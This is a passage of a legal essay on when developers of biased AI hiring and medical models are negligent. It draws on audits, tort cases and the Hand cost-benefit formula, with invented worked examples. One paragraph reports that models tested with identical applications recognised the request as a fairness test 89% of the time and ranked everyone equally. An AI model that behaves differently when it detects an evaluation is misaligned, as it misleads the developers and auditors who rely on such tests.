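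A developer can also be careless before it has a model to test. Pasquale, in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, argues that companies should compensate people harmed by faulty training data, and pay punitive damages if they use such data repeatedly or wilfully. Some data are inaccurate, for example because "MS" in a patient record can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. Other data are accurate but wrong for the task, such as a collection of skin images with too few dark-skinned patients. Pasquale would hold companies responsible for the predictable errors that follow, particularly if they did not disclose the limits of their data.

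Pasquale draws on *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital owes its patients several duties of its own, including reasonable care in maintaining safe equipment. He suggests that developers should take similar care in choosing their data. This is only an analogy, and a hospital has a much closer relationship with its patients than a developer has with the strangers its model will assess.

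Pasquale's approach avoids the problem of opacity, because a developer can count the dark-skinned patients in a dataset before training begins. The approach works best for a tool with one task and a known population. A general language model learns from a vast amount of text, and it is unclear what would make that text representative for all the model's possible uses.

Representative data can still produce a biased model if the developer predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial tool that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted future health-care costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower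 scores. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool's developer could have argued that the harm was hard to foresee, since the tool predicted costs about equally well for both races. That argument is much weaker for a developer that now uses spending to measure illness, or arrests to measure crime, because there has been a published warning since 2019 that such substitutes can hide a difference between groups.

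### Audits of language models

Published audits give developers of language models similar warnings. An, Huang and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT alone, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), and published results for five models in 2025. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés, assigned the experience, education and skills at random, and added names that suggested a race and a sex. Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than equally qualified white men.

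Even a small difference in scores matters to applicants near a cut-off. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men only 0.30 points below white men. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify, and the bias would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7.

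More recent models show a different pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on whether to call job candidates, giving each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, who wrote it, suspect that later training meant to correct bias is the cause. If they are right, a developer that corrects a model for bias should expect that the correction may go too far.

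The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores in the 2025 study, but Gao and colleagues found that it answered yes more often for men. In *Fragile preferences*, a 2026 study of how the order of options affects models, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time when comparing a man with a woman. Yet when Keita and colleagues had the same model estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, its estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions. Part of that gap came from other differences in wording between the versions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

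The most reassuring results come from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. They warn against treating this as proof of fairness. They used only 12 basic profiles in each field, signalled race and sex only through names, and could not rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

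A court should judge a developer by what was known when it acted. The 2026 results are not evidence that a developer was careful in 2023, and the developer could not have known then about audits published in 2026. For a developer releasing a hiring tool today, the newer results weaken Páez's claim that bias is foreseeable by default, at least where names are the only clue to race. Testing is still needed, because the earlier audits found bias that varied with the model and the task.

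A developer might argue that it expected bias against Black applicants and was surprised to find bias against white men. That surprise is a weaker defense if the court describes the harm as bias by race or sex, because the developer did foresee that kind of harm. The same test would also have revealed bias in either direction.

### What a developer should have known

A developer's own tests are the strongest evidence of foreseeability, because a developer that has measured a disparity knows about it. A specific complaint about its product is also strong evidence. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about HireVue, whose software analysed applicants' faces in video interviews. According to Páez, HireVue had said that facial movements made up 29% of a candidate's score. The complaint warned that tracking eye movements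 could disadvantage autistic people. After that, HireVue could hardly have argued that low scores for autistic applicants were unforeseeable. It announced in January 2021 that it was ending the facial analysis.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is fair. Kim and Eisler note that rejected applicants often do not know that software assessed them, and they see only their own result.

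Lawsuits against other companies can also give notice. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty in the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that its software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The iTutorGroup case gives little notice of subtle bias in a trained model, because the company was accused of using age directly. Selbst cites a comparable data security case, *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that an FTC guidebook and the agency's earlier complaints and settlements had given the hotel company fair notice. The issue there was whether Wyndham knew what the law required, but similar evidence could also help prove that a company could foresee a danger.

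Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, courts treat a defendant as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed, so a developer cannot escape liability just by avoiding tests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a product liability case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. If courts apply the same standard to AI, a developer will have to follow published research on bias and compare results between groups before release.

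A developer might rely instead on *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), but the case is a poor analogy for a bias that was in the model from the start. A man slipped on a piece of waxy paper on the museum's steps, and New York's highest court held that a general awareness of litter was not notice of that particular piece of paper, which might have fallen only minutes earlier. The developer would argue that knowing some hiring tools are biased is likewise not the same as knowing that this one is. But unlike the museum, which did not drop the paper, the developer built the model and could have examined it for as long as it liked before release.

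A developer has constructive knowledge only of what a reasonable test would have found, which depends partly on the test's size. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in 5.8% of pairs, and it favored the candidate with the white-sounding name in about two-thirds of those. A developer that tested 200 pairs would expect about 12 with different decisions, split roughly eight to four, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, it would expect about 58, split roughly 40 to 18, which is unlikely to be chance. If a developer did not test, a court would have to decide which test a careful developer would have run.

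The test must also resemble real use. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under names associated with different races, the models gave every candidate the same rank. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They rarely did so when the applications also differed in quality, as real ones do. A developer that tested only with identical applications would have learned very little about how its model treats real applicants.

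### Uses the developer did not intend

In 2020, Selbst wrote that every AI product on the market had a specific and limited purpose. He thought more general systems might, paradoxically, widen what counts as foreseeable, because their makers would know the systems could do almost anything. General-purpose language models are now systems of this more general kind.

The developer of a general-purpose model can easily foresee that customers will use it to screen job applicants. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* cites an estimate that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, and the published audits test general models on this task. Forbidding the use in the model's terms is one precaution, but it is weak evidence of reasonable care if the developer knows that customers ignore the ban. Unusual uses are harder for the developer to foresee.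 If a housing charity asks a chatbot to rank families by how grateful they sound, and the ranking favours native English speakers, the charity is in a much better position than the developer to foresee the harm.

A customer's instructions can trigger bias even in ordinary use. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how models whose weights anyone can download respond to the wording of job advertisements. Inclusive language led the models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to penalise those candidates. A developer cannot test every advertisement, but it can test common types and warn employers about the results. An employer that receives such a warning should foresee the effect of its wording.

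It is also foreseeable that a human recruiter will fail to correct a biased model, even if the developer says it expected the recruiter to catch any bias. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with or without recommendations from simulated AI systems. They showed little racial bias without recommendations, but copied the bias when the recommendations were biased.

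### Combinations of traits

A model can show little racial bias overall and still score Black men much lower than white men. VoxDev reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points above white men, white women 0.223 above, and Black men 0.303 below. If each racial group had equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants as a whole would score only about 0.07 points below white applicants. A developer that tested for race alone would therefore see less than a quarter of the penalty for Black men.

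In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that match résumés to job descriptions, using more than 500 of each. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%, and in some comparisons disadvantaged Black men every time. Developers have therefore had public warning since 2024 that they should test for bias across combinations of race and sex.

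It is less clear how many other combinations developers should test. Two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups make 12 combinations. Adding two age bands and whether the applicant has a disability makes 48, so a test set of 4,800 people would have an average of only 100 in each. A court could reasonably expect a developer to test combinations that research or complaints have already identified, and to look further when a result seems odd. Some biases may involve traits that few developers think to check. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, one audit of a version of GPT-3.5 found no racial or gender bias but found discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Pregnancy is an obvious trait to test in a hiring tool because American employment law protects it. The case for testing political affiliation is weaker because most private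 employers in the United States are not barred from considering it.

### Bias that appears after release

A model that passed its tests can become biased when the applicants change, when an employer uses it differently or when the developer updates it. Old tests are a poor guide to new versions. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reversed GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for white-sounding names, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. A developer that replaces a model but relies on the old test results is taking a foreseeable risk, even if the new model turns out to be fairer.

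Pasquale argues that developers have a continuing duty to look for anomalies and fix them before they cause great harm. Traditional product law imposes a narrower duty. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Not every state accepts this duty, and a duty to warn does not necessarily include a duty to monitor or repair.

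The case for monitoring is stronger for AI that a developer runs on its own servers. A carmaker no longer controls a car it has sold, but a company hosting a résumé screener processes every application, knows who its customers are and can change the model for all of them at once. It may not know the applicants' race or age, or whom the employer hired, so it may need the employer's help to measure bias. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has much less control, and the companies that use the model would be responsible for most of the monitoring.

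The museum case is a better comparison. A developer may not be careless for missing a disparity the morning after an update creates it, but a court could find that the developer should have known if the disparity lasted six months and the developer held data that would reveal it.

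## How does the cost-benefit test apply to a biased model?

If a developer should have foreseen a bias, a court has to decide how much the developer should have spent on preventing it. The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug readjusted its ropes. It drifted downriver until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier, and the court concluded that he had made up his excuse.

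The barge's owner wanted compensation, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless with its own barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

**B < P × L**

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and that a bargee must be free to go ashore at times. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had a good excuse. The owner therefore recovered just two-thirds of its losses from the sinking.

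The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a barge has a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2,000. Spending $1,500 to remove the whole risk saves $500 overall, while spending $2,500 wastes $500.

Most precautions only reduce a risk. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, therefore treats P as the change in probability that the precaution brings about. If it lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, the test becomes

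**B < (P₀ − P₁) × L**

Under the marginal test, a bargee who lowers the risk of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 0.5% prevents an expected loss of $1,500. The owner need not pay more than that for him, even though the expected loss without him is $2,000. For a model that assesses thousands of people, the expected loss prevented is the expected number of harms prevented multiplied by the average loss per harm.

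Courts occasionally have real figures. Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* uses the example of *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988), in which a bank examined the signatures on only a small random sample of cheques. Zapata lost money to forgers and argued that the bank should have examined every cheque. The bank won because doing so would have cost about $125,000 more a year and prevented few forgeries, if any. A developer could use the same argument against a demand for endless bias tests, but only if it had evidence that the extra tests would find very little.

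### What belongs in B, P and L

The burden B includes the cost of testing a model, collecting better data and retraining it. It also includes the benefits that people lose if the fix delays the model's release or makes it less accurate. B may include the legal risk of making the fix too.

Scholars disagree about whether B, the burden of taking a precaution, should include costs that fall on outsiders. Perry (2024) argues that it should, using the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected injuries. The passengers are medical practitioners, and their late arrival at the hospital would cost the public $480 in lost care. Slowing down would therefore cost $530 in total, more than the injuries it would prevent, but a court that counted only the $50 would find the driver negligent for not slowing down.

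Similarly, if a company held back a diagnostic tool for a year to collect more images of dark skin, patients whom the existing version would have helped would bear part of the cost. A court that ignored them would overstate the case for delay. But not every lost benefit deserves weight. If some employers like a screener because it turns away older applicants, their disappointment should not count against correcting it.

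P is the probability that the bias will harm a person in the affected group, and L is what that person loses, such as pay, medical treatment or liberty. Both cover everyone the developer could foresee harming. A single plaintiff can recover only her own losses, but a court deciding whether the developer was careless should also count the harm that the same precaution would have prevented for others.

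### A worked example

In this invented example, a screener handles 100,000 job applicants a year, 60,000 from group A and 40,000 from group B. It selects everyone who scores above a fixed cut-off for an interview. The screener selects 10% of group A and would select 10% of group B if it worked properly, but model error alone lowers group B's rate to 9%. The developer could correct part of the error by removing proxy features, such as postcode, that stand in for group membership.

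| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in group B | 40,000 × (10% − 9%) | 400 |
| Total harm, at $5,000 per rejection | 400 × $5,000 | $2 million |
| Rejections that removing proxy features prevents | Assumed | 240 |
| Harm prevented | 240 × $5,000 | $1.2 million |
| Cost of removing proxy features | Assumed | $150,000 |
| Break-even loss per rejection | $150,000 ÷ 240 | $625 |

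A developer that leaves the proxy features in fails the test because it saves $150,000 but costs applicants $1.2 million. The test compares the cost of removing the features with the harm that removal would prevent, not with the total harm of $2 million. If removal cost $1.5 million, the test would not require it, because the cost would exceed the harm prevented, even though it would be less than the total harm. Each further fix for the remaining 160 wrongful rejections needs a separate calculation.

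The value of $5,000 is the most doubtful assumption. These applicants lose an interview, not necessarily a job. If one interviewee in ten is hired, and the job is worth $50,000 more to her than her next-best option, the lost interview is worth $5,000 on average. A jury would not need to settle on an exact value, because it would only have to decide whether the average wrongful rejection costs more than the break-even figure of $625. The developer's estimate of 240 could also be far too high without changing the result, because at $5,000 each, the fix is worth its cost once it prevents more than 30 rejections.

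Lost accuracy could change the result. Suppose some proxy features also carry useful information, and removing them makes the screener reject other qualified applicants. If each of those rejections also costs $5,000, the fix is still worthwhile if it causes fewer than 210.

The screener passes the four-fifths rule because group B's selection rate is 90% of group A's. But the rule doesn't factor in an employer's cost of reducing a disparity, so a developer that relied on the ratio would leave out a fix worth eight times its cost.

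The result also depends on the fixed cut-off. If the employer instead had a set number of interviews to offer, each group B applicant whom the fix let in would displace someone else. Counting those people's losses as Perry counts the hospital's would add $1.2 million to B, and the fix would fail the test. A court should reject that calculation, because the displaced applicants would be losing interviews that they got only through the screener's error. But the calculation shows a problem with adding up everyone's gains and losses. When people compete for a fixed number of places, most of what discrimination takes from one person goes to another, so the harm can almost disappear from the total.

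The developer also has to decide whether to test for a flaw that may not exist. Suppose a test costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw in the example. Correcting the flaw would produce a net benefit of $1.05 million, so the test has an expected value of $105,000 and the developer should run it. The test would not be worthwhile if the chance of finding the flaw were below about 4%.

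### Putting a price on discrimination

The calculation counts lost pay as a legal injury, but American negligence law often does not recognise purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This might cover a chatbot that persistently abused job applicants because of their race, but it would be harder to argue that it covers a small statistical error in a screener.

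Lost income is comparatively easy to value. *Damages*, a survey of American tort remedies, explains that pecuniary damages aim to replace the money a plaintiff lost, while a separate category covers losses that have no market price. Being turned away because of one's race is a lost opportunity and also an insult, and the insult belongs in the second category.

The US Supreme Court has rejected one way of putting a dollar value on the violation of a right. Open Casebook's *Damages* reproduces a jury instruction from a suspended teacher's case, which invited jurors to value a constitutional right by its importance in the American system of government. The jurors awarded $275,000 in compensation. In *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), the Court ruled that jurors may compensate a plaintiff for actual injuries, including distress and humiliation, but not for the abstract value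 of the right. An applicant rejected by a biased model may have no humiliation to prove if she never learns why she was rejected.

Harm to a group is even harder to include. If a screener keeps turning away qualified people from one group, others in the group may stop applying, and the employer will train its next model on data from a workforce with fewer of them. No individual plaintiff can claim these losses, but they could still affect a close decision about breach. If each wrongful rejection in the example cost the applicant only $500, the $150,000 fix would prevent $120,000 of individual harm. The test would then require the fix only if the jury valued the harm to the group at more than $30,000.

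Using wages to measure L also gives less protection to people who earn less. Suppose two screeners have the same error rates and the same cost of repair, but one is for permanent office jobs and the other is for temporary warehouse work. If a lost interview is worth $5,000 for the office job and $500 for the warehouse job, the formula requires the developer to fix only the office screener. Yet $500 may matter more to a warehouse worker than $5,000 does to someone with savings. Weil's account of economic efficiency has the same weakness because it weights people's preferences by what they would pay to satisfy them, and poorer people can pay less.

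Past discrimination can make this worse by lowering the wages that experts use to calculate later losses. California addressed part of the problem in 2019 by barring courts from reducing awards for lost earnings because of the plaintiff's race, ethnicity or gender. When assessing breach, a court could go further and give every wrongful rejection the same value, whatever the job pays. American safety regulators already do something similar when they give every prevented death the same value, regardless of the person's income.

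Some critics object to weighing cost against risk at all. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside her home. She lost because the risk was extremely small, but Lord Reid said that the difficulty of preventing such accidents should not count, and that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk to others. On this view, a developer whose screener created a substantial risk of discrimination would have to correct or withdraw it, whatever the cost.

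American discrimination law similarly does not accept cost as an excuse for disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average and therefore cost the fund more. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. A developer that deliberately uses sex to score applicants cannot justify doing so with the Hand formula. The formula is easier to defend for accidental disparities, where the developer has to choose among imperfect models with limited money to spend on them.

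### Who pays and who benefits

The usual version of the formula adds up all costs and harms, whoever bears them. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, wants courts to first compare the costs and expected losses of individuals. Suppose a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of $10,000 of damage to one resident's property, with 100 shareholders each bearing $10.01 of the cost. Under the usual formula, the company is not negligent if it doesn't spend the money, because $1,001 is more than the expected loss of $1,000. But each shareholder would be saving about $10 by exposing one person to an expected loss of $1,000, which Atiq considers hard to justify.

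Under his alternative, the court compares the cost to the person who would pay most for the precaution with the expected loss to the person who would lose most without it. If one is much larger, that counts in favour of the person bearing it. If they are roughly equal, the court moves on to the next pair. It compares the totals only if the pairs don't clearly favour either side.

Atiq uses this method to explain why some defendants have lost even though the cost-benefit arithmetic favoured them. Ford had calculated that an $11 safety feature would cost $137 million across all the vehicles and prevent only $49.5 million in harm, but a California jury found it liable for a fire in a Pinto. Each buyer would have paid $11 to avoid a small risk of burning to death. The case is weaker evidence about juries than it looks, because the judge kept the document containing those figures from the jury.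 Ford had also prepared them for federal regulators, about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over.

Under Atiq's method, the developer's duty to fix the screener would depend on who owns the developer, which is awkward because the screener and the applicants are the same either way. Removing the proxy features lowers each group B applicant's risk by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $30 to her. A sole owner would bear $150,000, so the comparison favours doing nothing. If 15,000 shareholders owned the developer equally, each would bear $10, the individual stakes would be about equal, and the totals would favour the fix.

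The result also depends on how precisely one identifies the victims. Suppose the proxy is attendance at one of a few colleges, and all 240 preventable rejections fall on the 2,000 applicants who went there. Each of them would gain $600 from the fix. Bias often concentrates harm like this, and an average across the whole group hides it. Atiq's approach is a useful warning about this, even if a court would not want to adopt it as a rule.

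Weil is concerned with the harm that remains after a defendant has taken every precaution the formula requires. In the example, 160 people a year would still lose interviews worth $800,000 in total. If the test required no further precautions, they would bear that loss, and the developer would have no reason to consider it when deciding whether to sell the screener. Weil argues that defendants should often pay a share of such losses when the victim is a stranger, even if neither side was careless.

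The formula also deters carelessness only if defendants expect courts to enforce it. In the example, a developer that cared only about money would spend $150,000 to avoid paying $1.2 million only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in eight. Rejected applicants rarely know that a model assessed them, so the real chance may well be lower.

### What courts and juries do with the formula

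Section 3 of the Third Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in deciding whether someone was careless. These are Hand's three variables, but the section does not require anyone to multiply them, and the word "primary" leaves room for others.

According to Jaeger, critics complain most loudly that the Restatement exaggerates the role of cost-benefit analysis in real cases. Judges give juries little guidance beyond the idea of a reasonable person. Hand himself acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that his factors are often impossible to quantify. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner, the Hand formula's most prominent supporter, accepted that juries would have to keep making rough estimates of the factors because lawyers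 seldom give them the figures.

The law professor Benjamin Zipursky would remove the Hand formula from negligence law. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) replies that this would repudiate a hundred years of tort law and theory. In a more modest defence, Weil grants that courts rarely calculate anything but thinks their vaguer tests are rough attempts to weigh the same costs and benefits.

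The shortage of figures is less of a problem for AI models than for barges. A developer can count the applicants, measure the error rates and calculate the cost of its engineers' time. Its records may also show that, before release, it compared the cost of reducing the bias with the expected harm. The value of a lost opportunity would still be open to dispute, but the other inputs could be unusually precise.

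Precise figures may not persuade a jury. Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated B, P and L in plain language. In one, a farmer chose a cheaper method that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. Participants were more likely to find him negligent when the safer method cost less, as the formula predicts. But 44% still found him negligent when he would have had to spend $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of a $4,000 loss. In all five experiments, participants judged the defendant more harshly when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost.

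In one experiment, the defendant was a company, a cricket club that had failed to install netting to protect people in a neighbouring park. The netting cost either $4 or $14,400. The price made no statistically significant difference to participants' judgments, but raising the chance of an injury from 1% to 40% did. Jaeger warns that this could be a chance result, and the other four experiments did not have a company as the defendant. Participants also read written summaries alone instead of deliberating as a jury. Even so, a developer should not expect jurors to excuse a known disparity just because its lawyers show that the fix was slightly too expensive.

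### Reasonable alternative design

Product liability offers a more concrete comparison. Under the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Choi notes that courts originally meant product liability to compensate victims without proof of fault, but that reasonableness now governs most of it.

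The alternative design in the example is the same screener without the proxy features. The plaintiff's expert could retrain the model and measure the change in wrongful rejections. That is much easier than building a safer car. Such alternatives should be easier to find because of model multiplicity, the existence of many similarly accurate models with different effects on groups. The inquiry resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative in a disparate-impact case.

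Atiq describes a case about cigarette lighters that illustrates the method. The plaintiff, Calles, argued that the manufacturer, Scripto, should have made its lighters childproof. Doing so would have cost $50 million, adding only cents to the price of each lighter, and avoided $200 million to $270 million in deaths, injuries and other damage. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find Scripto negligent on these facts, and the parties settled.

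Some states do not require the plaintiff to prove that an alternative design existed. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once the plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule would help a patient who cannot see how a diagnostic model works, but it would do little for a rejected job applicant, because product liability generally excludes purely financial losses.

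Choi also doubts whether a model that teams of people continually manage and update counts as a product. The design test does not cover some kinds of carelessness. A design may be reasonable if nobody could have built a better tool with the available data, but the developer may still be negligent for not warning hospitals that it had barely tested the tool on Black patients.

### Comparing models with people

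Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes comparing injury rates instead of searching for a missing precaution. An AI system would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI with people alone would set too low a standard, because AI can and should do better at many tasks, and that comparing it with other AI systems alone is often impossible because there are too few of them. The standard becomes stricter as safer systems take over more of the work.

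The idea suits driving, where officials record crashes and miles driven. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted that a company whose self-driving cars have fewer accidents than the baseline would owe nothing even when one malfunctions and kills someone. He also named discriminatory hiring and lending among the harms that AI already causes.

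Suppose, again using invented figures, that human recruiters assess 300,000 group B applicants a year and wrongly reject 3% of them because of bias, while AI screeners assess another 100,000 and wrongly reject 1%. The combined rate is 2.5%. The screener in the example has a rate of 1%, so it easily meets the standard, even though its developer could have lowered that rate to 0.4% for $150,000. If AI screeners did three-quarters of the assessments, the combined rate would fall to 1.5% and the screener would still pass.

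The standard can also hide bias if a court compares only overall error rates. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 4% of applicants from each group, while a model wrongly rejects 2% of group A and 5% of group B. If 60% of applicants are in group A, the model's overall rate is 3.2%, so it would pass the test despite treating group B worse than the recruiters did. A court would have to compare the rates for each group, which requires data on human mistakes that hardly any employer collects, because employers rarely follow up on rejected applicants.

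Counting errors also leaves out what kind of errors they are. When a model marks down every résumé that mentions a women's college, the mistake is much easier to find and correct than when a tired recruiter overlooks a qualified woman.

Developers have a good argument for getting credit when their models make fewer errors than people do. At the invented rates above, recruiters would wrongly reject 1,200 of the 40,000 group B applicants, while the screener would wrongly reject 400. If the threat of lawsuits drove the screener off the market, group B would be worse off. Diamantis wants companies to release every system that makes people safer overall, and a rule that punished all remaining errors could discourage that.

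But even if a model is less biased than human recruiters, that should not excuse a disparity the developer could have reduced cheaply. In negligence law, a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for leaving a sponge inside a patient when a simple count would have prevented it. Likewise, the developer in the example could have sold a better screener, at an extra cost of $150,000, instead of selling the flawed one or leaving the work to people. Whether that improvement was worth making does not depend on how biased human recruiters are.

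The recruiters' error rate does matter when the precaution is delaying release. Suppose that removing the proxy features takes six months, during which 20,000 people from group B apply. Recruiters would wrongly reject 600 of them and the existing screener 200, so delaying the screener until it is fixed would cause 400 more wrongful rejections. A careful developer could release the screener while working on the fix, but could not use the same comparison to justify putting off the fix for years.

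## When does further bias reduction stop being worth its cost?

After the developer in the worked example removes the proxy features, 160 applicants in group B still miss out on an interview each year because of model error. The developer could retrain the model for $400,000 and prevent 100 of those rejections. It could then collect new training data for $900,000 and prevent another 30.

| Round | Added cost | Rejections prevented | Harm prevented | Cost per rejection prevented |
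|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove proxy features | $150,000 | 240 | $1.2 million | $625 |
| 2. Retrain the model | $400,000 | 100 | $500,000 | $4,000 |
| 3. Collect new data | $900,000 | 30 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| All three together | $1.45 million | 370 | $1.85 million | About $3,900 |

Under the marginal test, the developer has to pay for the retraining but not for the new data, because the third round costs $750,000 more than the harm it prevents. A court that added the three rounds together would wrongly require the new data as well, because their total cost of $1.45 million is less than the $1.85 million of harm they prevent. The three rounds pass together only because the first is so cheap.

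Defendants can misuse totals too. If the new data cost $1.5 million, all three rounds would cost $2.05 million, and the developer's lawyers could argue that correcting the bias costs more than it is worth. Under that argument, the developer would not have to make even the $150,000 fix.

The test should assess steps separately only if a developer can take them separately. Suppose the retraining works only if the developer first spends $80,000 on better labels, which prevent no rejections by themselves. The labels would fail the test if assessed alone, but the right comparison is between the $480,000 cost of both steps and the $500,000 of harm they would prevent together.

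The second round is a close call. It passes only if a lost interview is worth more than $4,000, so a jury that valued the loss at $3,000 would excuse the developer from retraining. The third round would pass only at a value above $30,000. These figures count only one year of benefits. If the new data stayed useful for more than six years, they would prevent over $900,000 of harm, enough to cover their cost. Few hiring models last that long, but a good dataset can be reused after the model is retired.

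### When the remaining gap is too small to measure

As the bias shrinks, the developer also finds it harder to tell whether any is left. Even a perfectly fair screener would select slightly different proportions of the two groups in most years, by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For the original screener it is

**√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 60,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.19 percentage points**

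The original gap of 1 percentage point is therefore about 5.3 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. After the first round, the gap is 0.4 points, or 2.1 standard errors. Statisticians usually call a gap significant at about two standard errors, so a gap of this size would reach significance in a year's data only slightly more than half the time. After the second round, the gap is 0.15 points, or 0.8 standard errors. The developer would need more than six years of applicants for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

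An employer that uses the screener is less able to detect bias. With 2,000 applicants a year, split between the groups in the same proportions, even the original bias would produce a gap of less than one standard error. The developer can pool results from all its customers, which is a good reason to expect more testing from it than from any one employer.

A gap that nobody can measure may still do harm. In the example, 60 people would still lose interviews each year. But the developer could not confirm from selection rates that the new data had helped, and a court would struggle to find the developer careless for refusing to spend $900,000 on an improvement it could not verify. The developer could measure the effect more precisely by running the old and new models on the same applicants and examining every decision that changed, but paying someone to judge which decisions were right would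 add to the cost.

### Many models with similar accuracy

In the example, the developer knows in advance what each round will achieve. Real developers have to search, and model multiplicity gives them reason to expect that they will find a less biased model.

Suppose a model assesses 50 men and 50 women, and 25 of each are qualified. The first version wrongly rejects 10 women and wrongly selects 10 men, so it selects 35 men and 15 women. The second wrongly rejects five people and wrongly selects five people in each group, so it selects 25 men and 25 women. Both versions make 20 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate, and a developer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second.

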